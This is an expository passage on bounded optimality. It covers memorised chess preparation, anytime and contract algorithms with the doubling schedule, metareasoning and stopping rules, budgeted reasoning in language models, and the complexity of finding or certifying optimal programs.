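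Comparing a small tree with the unrestricted optimum can make this search unnecessary. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) shrinks decision trees while guaranteeing that their value stays within ε of the best policy of any size. No small tree can do better than that policy, so the result is also within ε of the best small tree. The method requires that a computer can calculate the best policy's value in advance, and that some small tree comes close to it. Such a tree sometimes exists. For a process with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues cut a tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of its performance. But *dtControl2+ε* saves space partly by allowing poor decisions in states that the system rarely reaches, and these may be the states that matter most in a safety-critical system.

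### Memorised chess moves

Chess players prepare for games by memorising moves. *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) treats this as an optimisation problem, using a model that first appeared in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (2021). Each player has a quick program to use during the game. Before the game, the player can consult a stronger program and memorise its moves for chosen positions, at a small penalty λ per position. A player who memorises a position must also memorise their own moves leading to it. The quick program plays in all other positions.

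In the first case, the opponent's program is fixed. A win is worth 1, so if a position arises with probability below λ, the penalty for memorising it exceeds the most it can gain. This leaves at most (L + 1)/λ positions worth considering, where L is the maximum number of moves in a game. For λ = 0.00001 and games of up to 200 moves, that is about 20 million. The algorithm works backwards through these positions and compares the value of memorising further with the value of switching to the quick program, which it estimates from sample games. It runs in polynomial time, and with high probability it finds a set of positions whose value is within ε of the best.

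If both players prepare, the best set for each depends on what the other has memorised. Orton gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by preparing differently, but says the proved bound on its running time is too large to be practical. A player who does well in equilibrium has to vary their moves at random, because an opponent could beat a predictable player by memorising a few lines. Perfect chess players with unlimited computation would not need this randomness.

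Orton tested the best-response algorithm on the chess program Stockfish, which had 10 milliseconds per move during the game and 50 for the memorised moves. To limit the computation, Orton considered only Stockfish's top two moves in each position. Preparation was very effective against an opponent that always played the move it rated highest. As the opponent's play became more random, preparation helped less and required more memory. Once the opponent often played moves about a pawn worse than its best, it lost more from these weak moves than it gained from being unpredictable.

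### Why are the proved classes so small?

None of these proofs covers all the programs a real computer can run. In the mail sorter, 40 bits are enough to specify any of the 2⁴⁰ ordered sequences, while a program that fills the eight-megabyte chess computer has about 67 million bits. The sorter's class leaves out some obvious designs, such as programs that look at the handwriting first and pick a suitable network, let several networks vote, or reuse one network's partial results in the next. Any of these might beat the optimal sequence on the same chip. Orton's chess player likewise chooses only which positions to memorise and can't improve the quick program. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge their agents are very simple, and think strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs.

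Orton gives a reason this is difficult to change. Identifying the best program for every game would include games that players win by factoring large numbers, and this would require knowing how efficiently a computer can factor, which is a famous open problem. Researchers have therefore tended either to prove broad facts about programs in general, such as whether an equilibrium exists, or to restrict the programs until they can find the best one, as in work on finite automata in repeated games.

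The performance lost to such a restriction is sometimes known. In the maze, limiting the controller to trees of depth two adds half a step to the average journey. No comparable figure exists for the mail sorter, because nobody knows the best unrestricted program for its chip.

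## How can a program do well without knowing how much time it has?

To find the best sequence of networks for the mail sorter, the designer had to know how likely each deadline was. Designers often lack this information. A trading program, for example, has to act when a price changes, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Designers can instead use algorithms that have a usable answer ready whenever someone stops them. Russell and Subramanian used this idea to build a single program that is close to the best for every deadline, provided it runs on a somewhat faster machine.

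### Anytime and contract algorithms

A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any moment, and its answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Newton's method for square roots is a simple example. To find the square root of 10, the method can start with a guess of 3 and repeatedly average the guess with 10 divided by the guess. The first step gives 3.16667 and the second gives 3.16228, which is correct to five decimal places. Someone who stops after the first step still has a fairly good answer.

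A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input and plans its work to fit. If it stops early, it may have nothing useful to return. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of approximation methods that fill in a large table. More time allows a better approximation, but a half-filled table may be worthless. The paper adds that contract algorithms tend to be simpler to construct and that strict guarantees about them are easier to prove. It traces anytime algorithms to Horvitz's work of 1987 and to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's 1988 work on planning under time pressure.

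A performance profile Q(t) gives the quality of an algorithm's answer after it runs for time t. For a contract algorithm, Q(t) is the quality when the user sets the running time to t in advance. The accuracy curve assumed for the mail sorter's networks is a profile of this kind. Designers usually don't know the exact profile for a particular problem beforehand, so they measure an average over typical problems.

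### Doubling the running time

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein described a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The program runs the algorithm for 1 unit of time, then starts again from scratch for 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

Consecutive runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units finish at times 1, 3, 7 and 15. An interruption at time 14.9 comes just before the 8-unit run finishes, so the program returns the answer from the 4-unit run. If the user had known the deadline, a single run could have used all 14.9 units, about 3.7 times as long as the 4-unit run.

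The same calculation works for any interruption after the first run. Runs of length 1, 2, 4, up to 2ⁿ finish at time 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Just before that moment, the longest finished run has length 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is:

(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

This approaches 4 but never reaches it, so by any time t the program has finished a run of length at least t/4. On a machine four times as fast, that run would have taken at least t on the original machine, so the program's answer is at least as good as the original machine's would have been if the user had known the deadline from the start. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, call this factor the acceleration ratio, which is its standard name.

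Without a faster machine, the loss in quality depends on the profile. For the mail sorter, a one-second network is 38 percentage points less accurate than a four-second one, but a five-second network is only about one point less accurate than a 20-second one. The guarantee also doesn't cover interruptions before the first run has finished, so a controller that has to be safe from the start needs a default action that requires no computing.

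### Is four the best possible factor?

The runs can grow by a ratio other than 2. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) notes that if each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the factor is a²/(a − 1). This equals 4 when *a* is 2, and 4.5 when *a* is 1.5 or 3.

Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing proved in 1999 that no schedule on one processor has a factor below 4. A short argument, adapted from the proof by Bernstein and colleagues for several processors, shows why. Each run should be longer than the last, since a shorter one adds nothing. Let H_k be the total time after k runs, and let g_k = H_{k+1}/H_k be the growth in total time from one run to the next. Just before run k + 1 finishes, the time is H_{k+1} and the longest finished run has length H_k − H_{k−1}. A schedule with factor r must therefore satisfy:

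H_{k+1} ≤ r · (H_k − H_{k−1}), or equivalently g_k ≤ r · (1 − 1/g_{k−1})

If r is below 4, then g² − rg + r is always positive, so r(1 − 1/g) is less than g for every g above 1. The growth would then have to shrink with every run. Since it cannot fall below 1, it would converge to a limit g satisfying g ≤ r(1 − 1/g). No such g exists, so no such schedule exists.

More processors reduce the factor. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best possible value for m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m, which is about 2.6 for two processors, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten.

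The average ratio is also lower than the worst-case ratio. With doubling, the ratio rises from about 2 just after a run finishes to about 4 just before the next one does. If the interruption is equally likely at any time over a long period, the average is about 3. López-Ortiz and colleagues show that a different schedule does better on average than the one that is best in the worst case. By their formula, making each run about 2.4 times as long as the last lowers the average to 2.91 but raises the worst case to 4.12.

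Sometimes a designer has a rough idea of the deadline. Angelopoulos and Kamali give the example of a medical system that doctors will probably consult just before a scheduled operation. The designer can stretch the doubling schedule so that one run finishes exactly at the predicted time. If the prediction is right, the factor is only 2, and the worst case is still 4. But if a doctor asks a moment too early, the longest run has not finished and the factor returns to 4. Planning to finish 10% early avoids this for requests that come up to 10% early, and raises the factor at the predicted time only to 2.2. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, observe that infinitely many schedules share the optimal worst case, and give ways to choose among them based on how much the designer cares about different prediction errors.

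### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Computer scientists routinely ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. Russell and Subramanian apply the same tolerance to agents. Let kM be a version of machine M that is k times as fast, or has k times as much memory. Let V\*(l, M, n) be the lowest score of program l on M in any environment of complexity n, where n might be the number of cities in a route-planning problem. Program l has *worst-case asymptotic bounded optimality* if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀:

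V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

The average-case version uses the expected score over a set of environments **E**, and requires a k such that, for every l′:

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**)

The same k has to work against all rival programs. Neither definition limits the size of k, so a program that needs a machine a million times faster could still qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that qualifies unless k were enormous. On the faster machine, the program does at least as well as the best program does on a machine k times slower. Under the worst-case definition, this holds only for environments above a certain complexity.

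In ordinary complexity theory, making the machine k times faster is equivalent to giving the algorithm k times as much time. The two differ for an agent, because its program determines when it acts and its score depends on that timing. A program that stops after two seconds will not use a longer allowance, and a slow program may act too late even with more time allowed. Russell and Subramanian regard slowing the whole environment down by a factor of k as a less realistic version of speeding up the machine.

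The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case. An algorithm is optimal if, on large inputs, its worst-case running time is at most a constant times that of any other algorithm for the problem. To express this in terms of agents, suppose that a correct answer earns a positive score that falls as running time increases, and that anything else earns zero. Making the machine k times faster divides the running time by k, so the same programs satisfy both definitions. Merge sort qualifies among methods that sort by comparing items, because its running time grows in proportion to n log n and no such method's worst-case time can grow more slowly. Bubble sort does not qualify because its time grows as n², so on a long enough list it is slower than merge sort even on a machine k times faster, however large k is.

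### One program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian combine this definition with the doubling construction. Their universal program is a sequence of smaller programs, each asymptotically bounded-optimal for one fixed deadline, and the deadlines double from one program to the next. The whole sequence is then asymptotically bounded-optimal however the score depends on time, as long as the ranking of the available actions stays the same.

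Their example uses the same three decision rules as before (qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7; run times 2, 5 and 7 seconds). For deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the best programs are no rule at all, the first rule, the first rule again, and the third rule. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the expected scores are:

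| Program | Original machine | Four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Best program for this deadline distribution | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The theorem compares the universal program on the faster machine (0.55) with the best program on the original one (0.25). Compared with the best program on the same machine, the universal program scores 0.09 lower on the original machine and about 0.03 lower on the faster one. Russell and Subramanian also simulated a universal program for the mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, it had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal sequence on the original machine at every letter arrival rate they tried.

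The universal program also needs a stopping condition. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can stop when the signal arrives. If time instead has a fixed cost per second, the designer has to supply an *aspiration level*, which is the quality that the best program for that cost reaches by the time it acts. With a cost of 0.05 per second, the best program on the original machine is the third rule alone, so the aspiration level is 0.7. The universal program on the faster machine reaches this level after 2.75 seconds and stops. The designer can use the same program for all time costs, but still has to know the cost to set the level. A program without an aspiration level would have to estimate whether more computing was worthwhile.

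The factor of 4 comes from not knowing the deadline, and it multiplies any extra speed the smaller programs need. If the program for deadline j needs a machine k_j times faster to match its rivals, the universal program may need one that is faster by 4 times the largest k_j. The theorem assumes the smaller programs are already available, so if nobody can find good ones for known deadlines, the universal program will be poor too.

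### Combining modules

Most practical systems consist of several modules, where one module's output is another's input. Suppose a robot has six seconds to divide between a vision module and a route planner, and its chance of finding a good route is the product of their accuracies. Both modules are 90% accurate after four seconds, but after two seconds vision is 80% accurate and the planner is 70% accurate. Two seconds of vision and four of planning give a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of a good route, while four seconds of vision and two of planning give 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

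Even if both modules are anytime algorithms, the pair behaves like a contract algorithm, because an interruption during the vision stage leaves the robot with no route. The solution is to find the best way to divide each total running time between the modules, then run the whole chain repeatedly, doubling the total each time. Russell and Subramanian report a result by Zilberstein and Russell that a computer can find the best division in time proportional to the size of the system, if the modules form a tree in which each takes input from a limited number of others. The resulting system is near-optimal only among systems built from the same modules in the same arrangement, which excludes systems with a better planner or a single network that does both jobs.

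### Language models on a token budget

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Users often limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in this reasoning to save time or money. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when a model reaches its limit: a correct answer, a wrong answer, or no answer. A model that has no answer yet is like a contract algorithm that someone has stopped too early.

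A simple remedy is to cut off the reasoning and force the model to answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tried this on mathematics and programming problems, cutting off the reasoning between 10% and 90% of the way through. Accuracy generally rose with later cuts, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. But after early cuts, they often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer, so this method does not limit the total time. They also asked models to hurry. Some models then abandoned their reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer. These failures accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through.

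In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to cope with interruptions, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens. They cut each chain at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had the model write short answers from the reasoning up to that point, and rewarded correct ones. The model had no advance information about where the cut would come. Maximising the average reward over these budgets is like choosing the mail sorter's sequence for a known distribution of deadlines.

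They compared the result with GRPO, a standard training method that rewards only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| GRPO | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| New method, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9 | 52.7 |
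| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four budgets | 46.0 | 52.5 |

Training for interruptions barely reduced performance at the full budget. But most of the improvement over GRPO came from other parts of the method. The version that rewarded reasoning only at the full budget gained 1.9 of the 3.0 points in the first column. That version was still trained to write answers from unfinished reasoning, and it used a less noisy estimate of which reasoning had helped.

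Qi and colleagues point out that doing well on average over budgets is a weaker property than being competitive at every budget. A model with a high average could still do badly at one budget or on one kind of problem. The doubling construction has the stronger property, because its factor of 4 holds on each problem and for each interruption after the first run. However, the trained model can continue its reasoning from where it stopped, while the doubling construction starts from scratch each time.

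The proof for doubling also assumes that more time never makes an answer worse, which is not always true of language models. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced models to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to finish. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the minimum reasoning length for any model or dataset tested. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, though they stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as their reasoning grew longer.

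Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, tested seven models at a series of budgets. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-oss-120B averaged 43.9% over the budgets but scored 32.0% at the largest one, so its accuracy must have fallen at some point. Their summary score, the Anytime Index, does not show such falls because it uses the best result up to each budget. A real system could match those best results on average by keeping its answer from the budget where accuracy usually peaks, but only if someone had measured the peak on similar problems. Zhang and colleagues also showed models pairs of good and bad partial reasoning before each problem. Averaged over three benchmarks, this raised GPT-oss-120B's index from 54.7 to 65.8 and Grok-3's from 47.6 to 51.6.

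If accuracy can fall with more running time, the answer from the longest finished run may be worse than an earlier one. A reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, would let the system keep the best answer so far. The system could still miss a good answer that appears only at a run length it never tried.

Another approach is to give the unfinished reasoning to a different model. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model read reasoning cut off at 1,500 tokens and chose an answer. Across seven reasoning models and five benchmarks, it was right 4.1 percentage points more often than the original models when they had to answer at the same point. This method cost about a third as much as full reasoning, though harder tasks still benefited from longer reasoning.

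Systems can also use something like an aspiration level. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a controller that checks intermediate answers and stops the reasoning when it accepts one. On 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, and correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The controller accepted a wrong answer 25 times, but in 23 of those cases the full reasoning would also have ended in a wrong answer. Unlike with Russell and Subramanian's aspiration level, there is no proof that an answer the controller accepts is good enough.

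## How should a program decide what to compute and when to stop?

A program that loses utility by taking longer to compute needs a rule for when to stop. In Russell and Subramanian's universal program, the designer supplies an aspiration level. Without one, the program has to judge whether the benefit of another computation outweighs the delay and, if several are possible, which to run. Researchers call this *metareasoning*.

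### The value of a computation

Suppose a program must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 0.5. Action B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.8, so its expected value is 0.4. A program that acts at once picks A and gets 0.5. Now suppose that one computation would reveal B's value but lower the program's score by c. Half the time the program would learn that B is worth 0.8 and switch to it, and otherwise it would stay with A. Its expected score would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 − c = 0.65 − c. This exceeds the 0.5 from acting at once if c is below 0.15, so in that case the program should run the computation.

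The computation helps only because it might change the program's choice. If B were worth either 0 or 0.4, the computation would still reveal B's value, but it would be useless because A is better in both cases.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation* for the general case. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it as the expected improvement in the decision from running a given computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. Stopping has a value of zero, so the program should stop when no computation has a positive value.

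For an anytime algorithm, a formula sometimes gives the best stopping time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) considers an algorithm whose answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, minus c for each second of delay. The program should stop at t = ln(k/c)/k, when further improvement no longer makes up for the value lost to delay. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If c doubles, the program should stop after 2.23 seconds, with a net value of 0.02. Both net values also subtract the loss from the 0.01 seconds that the program spends on the formula.

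The formula depends on a good estimate of k. If the answer improves half as fast as estimated, a program that runs for 9.16 seconds gains almost nothing once the value lost to delay is subtracted.

### A decision process made of computations

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the general problem as a Markov decision process in its own right. Its state is the list of results that the program's computations have returned so far. In each state, the program either runs another computation at cost c, or stops and takes the action that looks best given those results. A rule that makes this choice in every state is a metalevel policy, and its expected score is:

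V = E[max μ_i − cN]

Here N is the number of computations the program runs, and μ_i is the expected value of action i when it stops.

This limits how much an optimal policy computes on average. Computing can't gain more than knowing every action's true value from the start would, so the expected number of computations is at most that gain divided by c. In the example with A and B, that gain is 0.15, so with c = 0.02 the limit is 7.5 computations on average.

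The actual number of computations may have no limit. Suppose action A succeeds half the time, while B's success rate is either one-third or two-thirds, with equal probability. Each computation simulates B once. A success is worth 1, and each simulation subtracts 0.006 from the payoff. The best policy continues until B's simulated successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but the chance of needing more than 20 is about 3 in 10,000, and no number is certain to be enough. (Hay and colleagues put the chance of a tie recurring after two simulations at 1/3, but it is 4/9, the value used here.) A controller with a hard deadline therefore also needs an explicit time limit, which the designer can add by making elapsed time part of the state.

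Other problems do have a firm limit on the number of simulations. Suppose A succeeds with a known probability λ, while B's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n simulations of B, one more can improve the decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), because each new result shifts the estimate less than the last. Hay and colleagues use this to prove that the optimal policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. For λ = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the limit is 247. Only 30,876 combinations of successes and failures are possible up to that limit, so a computer can work out the best choice for each in advance.

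### Looking one step ahead

Most problems have far too many states for such a table. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. The program estimates how much each computation would help if it had to act immediately afterwards, and stops if none would help enough to justify the time it takes.

This rule can stop too early. Suppose B is worth 0.8 if the sum of two unknown numbers is even, and 0 if it is odd. One computation reveals whether the first number is odd, and another does the same for the second. After either computation alone, the sum is still equally likely to be even or odd, so the one-step-ahead rule gives each computation a value of −c. The program therefore picks A at once and scores 0.5. Running both computations first would score 0.65 − 2c on average, which is 0.61 if c = 0.02. Looking two steps ahead solves this problem, but it fails if the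 sum has three unknown numbers.

Hay and colleagues prove that the rule never runs a computation when the optimal policy would stop, though the two may choose different computations.

They also propose a "blinkered" rule for problems where each computation gives information about only one action. It considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same action. This solves the odd-and-even problem, because both computations are about B, but it can miss the benefit of studying two actions together. Suppose C is worth 0.4 or 0.8, and D is worth 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability in each case. C is better on average, and learning the value of C alone or D alone gives no reason to switch. But one time in four, C is worth 0.4 and D is worth 0.6, and learning both values would show that D is better. In simulated problems with 25 actions, the blinkered rule clearly beat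 the alternatives. The one-step-ahead rule stalled because soon no single computation could change its choice.

Even a one-step-ahead rule can work well in a game. Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the rule's assumption is untenable in general. Their Othello program used the rule anyway and easily beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a Go program that chooses moves by simulating the rest of the game. Their version estimated the value of further simulations, stopped early when that value was low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board with a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version. These results show that the rules are useful, but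 they don't prove that either program is the best for its machine.

### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, which brings back the regress that Ortega and colleagues described. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could also decide how to think about saving, how to choose a way of thinking about it, and so on.

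Some theorists answer by defining a limit to the whole hierarchy and calling an action rational if the best option at that limit leads to it. Thorstad objects that such limits have little to do with the problems real agents face, since each extra level is much harder to solve and soon adds little. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and accepting whatever is good enough. But as Thorstad points out, nothing guarantees that acting without further thought will be good enough.

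Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately. Agents usually face only the first few levels, and the best choice at a higher level may be not to deliberate at all. On this view, a good method can produce a bad decision. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick guesses may be a sensible policy overall, even though this guess is wrong. Similarly, a program with an optimal stopping rule may stop just before it would have found a serious mistake. Thorstad's view explains such cases, but it doesn't specify which stopping rule a designer should use.

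### Planning while the world changes

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, study agents that have to plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the agent either follows its current plan or spends the step improving it, and the world may change in the meantime. They model this choice as a decision process whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the planning algorithm.

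Lin and colleagues prove that the metareasoning problem is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem, but solving it still takes more computation than the planning it is supposed to control. Even setting up the metareasoning problem may require running the planner to the end, which would leave nothing to decide. Deciding how to divide time between planning and metareasoning is itself a metareasoning problem, which leads to a regress.

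They therefore use approximations. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, and these bounds fall as it plans. The metareasoner assumes that the agent will plan for at most one more step and that each bound will fall by between zero and the amount it fell last time. From this, it estimates how much another planning step would save. One version treats the falls for different actions as independent, while the other assumes that they stay in proportion to each other.

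They tested both versions on a simulated 100 × 100 grid with winds and compared them with simple rules, such as planning for a fixed number of steps at the start or planning with a fixed probability at every step. They ran each method 1,000 times per condition. The table shows the expected cost of reaching the goal with the agent's initial policy and with the best policy if planning were free. The ratio of the two is an upper limit on how much metareasoning could help. The last column is for the version that assumes proportional falls.

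| Test | Initial policy | Best policy, free planning | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, various costs of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat all the simple rules |
| Random winds, various costs of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat all the simple rules |
| Very high costs at the starting point | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Did well by moving away before planning further |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Little gain |
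| Same, with extra winds that help it recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than without them |

The fourth test shows how metareasoning can cause harm. Most winds blew the agent away from the goal whenever it stopped to think, and planning for one to three steps at the start was close to optimal. The metareasoner did well in many runs, but in others the wind carried it to unfamiliar places, where it had no record of how fast its bounds were falling. It then had to think again, which let the wind carry it further.

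Lin and colleagues tried looking several steps ahead, which should have reduced the tendency to stop too early, but performance was poor because their prediction errors accumulated.

### Fixing the policy in advance

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the designer fixes the metalevel policy in advance and judges the program as a whole. A program that makes rough estimates, or none at all, can then be better than one that reasons carefully about its own reasoning.

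For example, suppose half of a program's problems are the original choice between A and B, where one computation reveals B's value, and half are the odd-and-even version. Each computation lowers the score by 0.02. One program uses the one-step-ahead rule, and its estimates lower its score by 0.01 per problem. It scores 0.62 on the original problems and 0.49 on the others, an average of 0.555. A second program always runs two computations and estimates nothing. It wastes a computation on the original problems, but scores 0.61 on both kinds.

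The drawback is that the designer has to predict which problems the program will meet. Suppose there are also problems where B is obviously worthless. The second program wastes 0.04 on each of these, while the first wastes 0.01. If they make up more than about 65% of all problems, the first program is better.

The designer also has to find the policy. For the problem with 30,876 combinations, a computer can find it exactly, and the result is optimal among policies that use the same simulations if looking up an entry takes negligible time. For harder problems, designers have to approximate. Russell and Wefald worked out parts of their estimates beforehand so that the program could complete them quickly, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that approximations of this kind are optimal. Hüllermeier and colleagues have a similar impression of tools that automatically choose and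 tune machine-learning methods. One such tool, ML-Plan, decides when to stop searching for new methods and re-examine the most promising ones, but nobody has shown that its decisions are optimal.

### Language models that learn how long to reason

After every token, a reasoning model can either continue reasoning or start its answer. A developer can train it to make this choice by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracting a small penalty λ for each token. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to increase its average reward. The developer thus fixes a metalevel policy in advance, and the model need not explicitly estimate the value of any computation.

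The interruption training by Qi and colleagues (2025) has a similar design, but uses a range of token budgets instead of a penalty. The controller in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) stops the reasoning from outside the model. It saved 2.5 seconds per question but gave two fewer correct answers in 768 questions, so at face value each extra second of reasoning added about 0.001 correct answers per question. Stopping early was worthwhile if saving a second was worth more than a thousandth of a correct answer, though a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance.

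Neither method has a proof that its stopping decisions are optimal. Reinforcement learning on a large model may not find the best policy the model could represent. The theory of metalevel decision processes also assumes that, ignoring the time and other resources it uses, more computation never lowers the expected quality of a decision, but some language models become less accurate when they reason for longer.

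A developer can still prove something weaker. Suppose they have K finished stopping rules, such as controllers with different thresholds, and test each on n problems drawn at random from those the system will face. Scores lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule with the best test score has a true average within

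2 √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of the best rule among the K. For 20 rules, 768 problems and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.13. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 33,000 problems. The guarantee doesn't apply if the system later meets a different mix of problems, and all 20 rules could be poor. It also covers only average scores, so the chosen rule could still stop too early in the rare cases where a wrong answer does the most damage.

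## How hard is it to find the best program or to certify it?

A developer can test 20 stopping rules and be fairly sure of picking nearly the best of them. Bounded optimality instead compares a program with every other program its machine can run, and the difficulty depends on what the designer wants to do. *Finding the optimum* means producing a program with the highest expected utility. *Certifying optimality* means proving that no other program the machine can run has higher expected utility than a given program. *Certifying adequacy* means proving that a given program's expected utility is at least v, even if another program's is higher.

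### Trying every program

In principle, exhaustive search can both find the best program and certify it. Suppose the agent runs for a fixed time and the designer has a finite list of environments with their probabilities. The designer can run every program in every environment, average each program's scores and keep the program with the highest average. This also certifies that the program is the best, because the designer has scored all the others.

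The chess computer that Russell and Subramanian describe has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, which allows 2^(2²⁶) programs. A computer that tests a billion programs a second would take about seven months to test every program of 54 bits, which is less than seven bytes. A million such computers could test every program of about 74 bits in the same time.

Some problems have enough structure to allow a shortcut. For example, dynamic programming finds the mail sorter's best sequence without listing all 2⁴⁰ candidates. For other problems, hardness theorems show that a shortcut that always works probably doesn't exist.

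### Machines without limits on time or memory

Exhaustive search would at least end on a real machine, but on an idealised machine with unlimited time and memory, even certifying that a program is adequate can be impossible. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given agent program would ever open a certain valve. For any program P, we could write an agent that runs one step of P per turn and opens the valve if P finishes. The checker could then determine whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

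Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, generalises the argument. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Optimality can be such a property. If all that matters is keeping the valve shut, the optimal programs are exactly those that never open it.

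The agent in this example answers within a fixed time on every turn, so a deadline for each action does not remove the problem. To remove it, the designer has to limit the memory or the number of turns. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program with no instruction for opening the valve is easy to certify. Designers can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to check.

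### Choosing what to compute

Finding an exact answer can take too long even when the limits of a real machine are taken into account. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* for three choices that most metareasoning systems have to make.

An agent may have to divide N steps of computing among several anytime algorithms that work on different problems, such as delivery routes in different cities. Even if the agent knows every performance profile exactly, deciding whether some division reaches a given total quality is NP-complete. This means it is NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed division in polynomial time.

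The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which asks whether a set of items contains a selection worth at least V that weighs at most C. Each item becomes an algorithm that achieves nothing during a set-up phase as long as the item's weight, then gains one unit of quality per step until it reaches the item's value. The agent has C + V steps to reach a total quality of V. The gains take V steps, which leaves C steps for set-up, so the agent can succeed exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. For example, suppose three algorithms have set-up times of 3, 4 and 5 steps and maximum qualities of 4, 5 and 6. With 16 steps, the agent can reach a total quality of 9 by running the first two, whose set-up takes 7 steps. No other combination reaches 9 in that time.

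The set-up phases cause the difficulty. If every profile is concave, so that each further step adds no more than the one before, the agent can simply give each step to the algorithm that gains most from it. Conitzer and Sandholm note that real profiles are usually not concave throughout. Some algorithms have set-up phases, and some start to improve again when they switch to a different kind of search. Even then, the problem is hard only when the numbers involved are very large. Dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the number of algorithms times N². For 20 algorithms and N = 10,000 steps, that is about two billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

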